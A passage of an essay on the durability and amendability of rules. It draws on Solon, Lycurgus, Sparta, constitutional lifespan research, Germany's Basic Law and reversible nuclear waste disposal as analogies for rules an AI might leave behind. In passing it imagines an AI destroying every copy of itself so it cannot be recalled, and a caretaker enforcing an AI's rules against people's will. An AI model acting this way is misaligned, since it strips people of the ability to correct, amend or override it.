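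People can get used to a bad law too, so the Athenians' acceptance would not have shown that Solon was right. They could still adjust his work through the courts. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, which ancient writers attributed to Aristotle, says that many of the laws were unclear, which left a great deal for the courts to decide. Some people thought Solon had done this on purpose to give ordinary citizens more power. The *Constitution* considers it more likely that the laws were unclear because no general rule can describe the best outcome in every case. The rules an AI leaves behind would have the same problem.

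According to the same work, Athens was peaceful for four years after Solon left, but in the fifth the factions couldn't agree on a chief magistrate. Peisistratus eventually made himself tyrant, though Herodotus says he kept the existing offices and laws. Plutarch writes that Solon, who had returned to Athens by then, warned people against Peisistratus without success. The laws therefore outlasted the political order they were meant to protect, and Solon's return didn't save that order.

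If these accounts are right, Solon's absence was like dormancy with a set end. It protected the laws from changes he might have made under pressure. Other Athenians still understood the laws while he was away, and could argue about them and write new ones. People living under an AI's design might have no comparable experts.

The story of Lycurgus, the Spartan lawgiver, is best treated as legend. Plutarch begins his life of Lycurgus by admitting that nothing about him is beyond dispute, and modern historians doubt that he existed. In the story, Lycurgus tells the Spartans that he must consult the oracle at Delphi and makes them swear to keep his laws until he returns. The oracle approves of the laws, and he sends its answer home, then starves himself to death so that the oath never expires. In one version, he has his ashes scattered at sea in case the Spartans bring his body home and decide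 that he has returned. An AI that destroyed every copy of itself so that people could not bring it back would be doing much the same.

Plutarch claims Sparta kept these laws for 500 years, but he also describes changes to them. Two kings added a clause that let the leaders overrule the assembly, and a powerful new board of magistrates, the ephors, appeared about 130 years after Lycurgus. The oath in the story evidently left plenty of room for reinterpretation.

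There is better evidence about the real Sparta, which failed to fix a serious decline in its number of citizens. Herodotus puts the number of Spartan men at about 8,000 in 480 BC. In the *Politics*, written in the following century, Aristotle says the number had fallen below 1,000 in a country that could support 30,000 infantry. He blames laws that let a few people accumulate the land, and a rule that took citizenship from men too poor to pay for the common meals. Historians still argue about how much of the decline was due to these laws and how much to war and a great earthquake. But if Aristotle was right, the citizenship rule also took the vote from the men with the most reason to change it.

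### How long constitutions last

Two ancient cities are too few to show whether rules generally last longer when people can change them. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, studied the written constitutions of independent countries since 1789 and estimated a constitution's life expectancy at 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if more groups had taken part in making them, if they were more detailed, and if they were easier to amend.

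Being easy to amend might help a constitution last because, when a rule stops working, people can change that rule and keep the rest. If they can't amend it, they have to put up with it, persuade a court to read it differently, or replace the whole constitution, including the parts they like. The United States seems to be an exception, because its constitution has been in force since 1789 despite being very hard to amend, but its courts have changed what much of the text means in practice.

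These results suggest that amendment and survival go together in constitutions, so an AI that wanted its design to last wouldn't necessarily do best by locking all of it. They don't prove that easy amendment makes a constitution last, because countries that agree to a flexible procedure may simply have calmer politics, and no statistical study can fully rule that out. Lasting isn't always good either, since a constitution can harm a minority for decades.

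Germany's Basic Law of 1949 combines both approaches. Two-thirds of each chamber of parliament can amend most of it, and they have done so more than 60 times. But Article 79(3) forbids amendments affecting the division of the country into federal states, the states' basic role in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters had seen the Nazis destroy the previous republic, so they had good evidence about what needed protection. An AI that permanently fixed the rules for a world without ageing would have no such history to learn from.

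Even this lock has ways around it. Judges decide what the protected principles require, and under Article 146 the Basic Law will cease to apply if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Honduras set aside a supposedly unamendable ban on presidents serving again. Overriding a rule this way could be welcome if the rule was a mistake, but dangerous if it was there to stop a president from staying in power.

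An unamendable clause also loses its force once enough officials, judges and soldiers stop obeying it. A caretaker that enforced an AI's rules could keep enforcing them even after people stopped obeying. Repair would therefore probably be harder under such a caretaker than constitutional history suggests.

An expiry date is another way to force a country to reconsider a rule, but it doesn't always work. Elem and Talmon mention Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. Other laws depend on it, so letting it lapse would cause trouble even if the original reason for it no longer applied. An AI's temporary rules could become permanent in the same way if people built other arrangements on them.

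### Nuclear waste that people can take back out

The most dangerous nuclear waste stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody can promise that a competent government will be there to guard it. Engineers therefore usually plan to bury it deep underground and then fill and seal the tunnels, so that the rock will contain it without anyone's care, even after everyone has forgotten about it.

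But if the engineers have made a mistake, sealing the tunnels makes it much harder to correct. Later generations may also find a better treatment for the waste, or want to use some of it. These are reasons to keep the waste retrievable for a while, which means keeping the tunnels accessible and the containers strong enough to move. However, open tunnels need pumps, ventilation and guards. If a war or an economic collapse drove the workers away, the waste would be less safe than if the engineers had sealed the tunnels earlier.

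France plans to dispose of radioactive waste deep underground while letting later generations change the plan. A 2006 law requires deep disposal to be reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue with the project or to reconsider earlier choices and change course. This includes building the repository in stages, adapting its design along the way, and being able to recover waste containers. Final closure will need its own law, so it can't happen just because a date has passed.

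A simple calculation shows why a limited period might be best. Suppose a repository has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cause 100 units of harm if it stayed there, and half of any remaining risk comes to light every 50 years and can then be removed. Suppose also that each year with open tunnels carries an expected loss of 0.02 units, because people might abandon the site. If *T* is the number of years the tunnels stay open, the net benefit compared with sealing them at once is

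10(1 − 2^(−*T*/50)) − 0.02*T*.

| Years open | Harm avoided by finding faults | Harm from staying open | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 140 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

With these invented numbers, about 140 years is best, and 500 years is no better than sealing the tunnels immediately. The same reasoning could apply to a temporary caretaker, because every year it could fail or somebody could capture it.

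People can sometimes recover waste that nobody meant to take out again. Between 1967 and 1978, West Germany put about 126,000 containers of less dangerous waste into an old salt mine called Asse II. Water later leaked in, and in 2010 the federal radiation protection office chose retrieval as the best option. Retrieval is planned to start in 2033, more than half a century after the last container went in. The example is hopeful in that the institutions survived and people still knew what was down there, but it also shows how slow and difficult a repair can be when nobody has prepared for it.

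Waste disposal is also unusually easy to reverse. The waste stays where people put it, they understand fairly well why it is dangerous, and nobody's way of life depends on keeping it in a particular tunnel. A later generation with good mining equipment could probably dig up even a sealed repository. Altered minds and newly created people would be much harder to deal with.
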